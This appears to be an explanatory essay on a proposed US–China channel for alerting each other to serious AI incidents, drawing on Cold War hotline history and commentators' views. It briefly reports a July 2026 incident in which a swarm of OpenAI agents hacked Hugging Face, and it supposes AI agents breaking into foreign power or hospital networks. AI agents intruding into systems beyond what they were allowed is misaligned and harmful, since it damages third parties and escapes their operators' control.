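Officials have described the incident channel only in outline. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other.

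| Step | What officials have said | What they have not settled |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A serious incident; in September Bessent spoke of threats to national security | How serious it must be, whether near misses count, and whether it must affect the other country |
| Sender | The government whose country's models are involved | Which office sends the alert, and how that office hears from the company |
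| Content | Nothing specific | Whether to name the model, its developer and the method of attack |
| Response | Nothing specific | Who answers, how soon, and whether the receiver owes any restraint or help |

In July 2026 a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. If they had broken into a Chinese platform instead, OpenAI would have had to notice, work out what had happened, and tell the US government. An American official would then have had to decide the incident was serious enough to report, get permission to admit it, and find someone in Beijing to tell.

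This could take too long. Even if OpenAI met New York's 72-hour reporting deadline, engineers at the Chinese platform would probably have found the intruders first. They would want to know which addresses to block and which flaw the agents had used, and American officials might be reluctant to tell them. The channel would therefore need to handle urgent questions from the victim as well as warnings from the culprit, though Bessent has described only the warnings.

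Open-weight models also complicate incident alerts. If criminals in a third country used GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI, to attack American hospitals, Z.AI would have no way of knowing about the attack or stopping it. China's government could hardly send an alert, and could at best respond to an American one.

An alert is valuable mainly because an accident can look like an attack. Christopher LaRoche of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, whose article EconoTimes summarises, warned of this risk. He thought the two countries lacked both common criteria for giving notice and a shared understanding of how to respond. An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on each side using the channel reliably.

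Imagine that American AI agents have entered the network of a Chinese power company, and that Chinese officials initially see a 30% chance that Washington did it on purpose. They believe that after a real accident Washington would send an alert 90% of the time. After a deliberate attack it would send a false alert 45% of the time, to cover its tracks. If an alert arrives, the chance that the attack was deliberate falls to

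(0.3 × 0.45) ÷ (0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 18%

If no alert arrives, the same reasoning raises it to 70%. The channel is useful even though one side might lie, as long as it would lie less often than it would tell the truth. But if an American official forgot to call, or was waiting for a lawyer, the silence would leave China more suspicious than if the channel had never existed. And if Washington were known to report only half of its accidents, the two figures would be 28% and 32%, so Chinese officials would learn almost nothing from an alert.

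### Calls that nobody answered

Some commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", which was actually a teleprinter link that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. They first used it in a crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, President Johnson told Moscow that the planes he was sending were only going to investigate. An AI alert would have a similar purpose, to explain something alarming before the other side draws its own conclusion.

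A less famous agreement, signed by the United States and the Soviet Union in 1971, is a better model. Each country promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The country that owned the weapon had to do everything it could to make it harmless. The agreement specified what would trigger an alert, who would send it and part of the response, all of which the AI channel still lacks or has only in outline. In 1987 the two governments added centres in both capitals, staffed day and night.

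Communication between Washington and Beijing has a poorer record. Lim and Kok recall that after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane, which made an emergency landing on a Chinese island, and the US ambassador spent hours trying to get an answer. Kurt Campbell, Biden's chief adviser on Asia, complained in 2021 that when the Americans had used the hotline, it rang for hours in an empty room. In August 2022, China suspended several military channels to protest a visit to Taiwan by the Speaker of the US House of Representatives. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

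Chinese officers often can't speak for their government until its leaders have decided what to say, and an angry leader may prefer not to pick up. Faulty equipment was seldom the reason calls went unanswered. Chinese strategists also argue that crisis lines encourage the United States to take risks close to China's coast by making those risks seem manageable. Isaac Kardon wrote in a 2023 Carnegie Endowment commentary that another collision like the one in 2001 would be nearly impossible to de-escalate, because the two countries have perhaps incompatible views of where American planes may fly.

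AI accidents may be a little easier to discuss. Neither country claims a right to let its AI agents get into hospital networks, and the next runaway system could embarrass either of them. A phone call between the two militaries has also helped at least once. In October 2020 General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, learned from intelligence reports that China feared an attack, and he phoned his Chinese counterpart to say that none was coming. The call worked partly because the two generals already knew each other. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, therefore recommends that the two governments make a habit of talking before they need to.

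### First steps or free promises?

Supporters of the September agreement make modest claims for it. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that an alert system would require the two sides only to admit that they are vulnerable to the same things, not to trust each other first. Named contacts and an agreed way of classifying incidents would help each side establish the facts early. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, expected the substance to come later, once there was more trust. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing said working-level contacts might make the relationship less dependent on the two presidents, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

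The objection to these commitments is that a government gives up nothing by making a promise nobody can check. The objection is strongest for the understanding on military decisions, because outsiders can't tell whether a weapon waits for a person's approval. The approval itself may also mean very little. If a system proposes 600 targets in ten hours and one officer has to approve them all, she has a minute for each, yet her government could truthfully say that a human was involved in every strike.

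The nuclear promise is just as hard to check, but this matters less because each leader already wants humans to decide whether to use nuclear weapons and so has little reason to cheat. For the same reason, the promise changes little.

Critics tend to miss how the incident channel differs. Nobody can check beforehand whether a government will send an alert, but once a serious accident becomes public, the other government knows whether it received one. In April 1986 the Soviet Union said nothing about the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant until Swedish monitors detected the radiation two days later. Within five months, governments responded by negotiating a convention that requires countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours. The United States and China both joined it. An AI accident would be easier to conceal because it may leave nothing like radiation for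 neighbours to detect, but one that damaged a bank or a hospital abroad would be hard to hide for long.

Governments would also have reasons not to send an alert. A government would be admitting that its companies had lost control of something, perhaps while they were trying to sell the same product abroad, and it might have to reveal a flaw that others could exploit. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, thought the mechanism would be easy to achieve but told Lim and Kok that the question was whether anyone would use it effectively. Private companies will usually be the first to know about an incident, but Harjani pointed out that they had no part in the mechanism.

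Even a working channel would not prevent accidents. Abiri calls it a good first step but notes that it operates only after something has gone wrong. Abiri wants the governments to discuss next what developers must do before they release a powerful system. On 23 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had suggested to the UN Security Council that countries begin with small agreements they could all accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify them, and then create a global alert system. Washington and Beijing started with the alerts, probably because verifying a ban would have brought back the difficulties of inspection.

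Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by EconoTimes, thought cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of technical information that give away nothing sensitive. A daily test message between Washington and Beijing would be even simpler. It would reveal no technology, and both governments would find out within a day if nobody was answering. American and Soviet operators tested their own link every hour, and the Americans sent passages from Shakespeare and Mark Twain to check that someone was reading.
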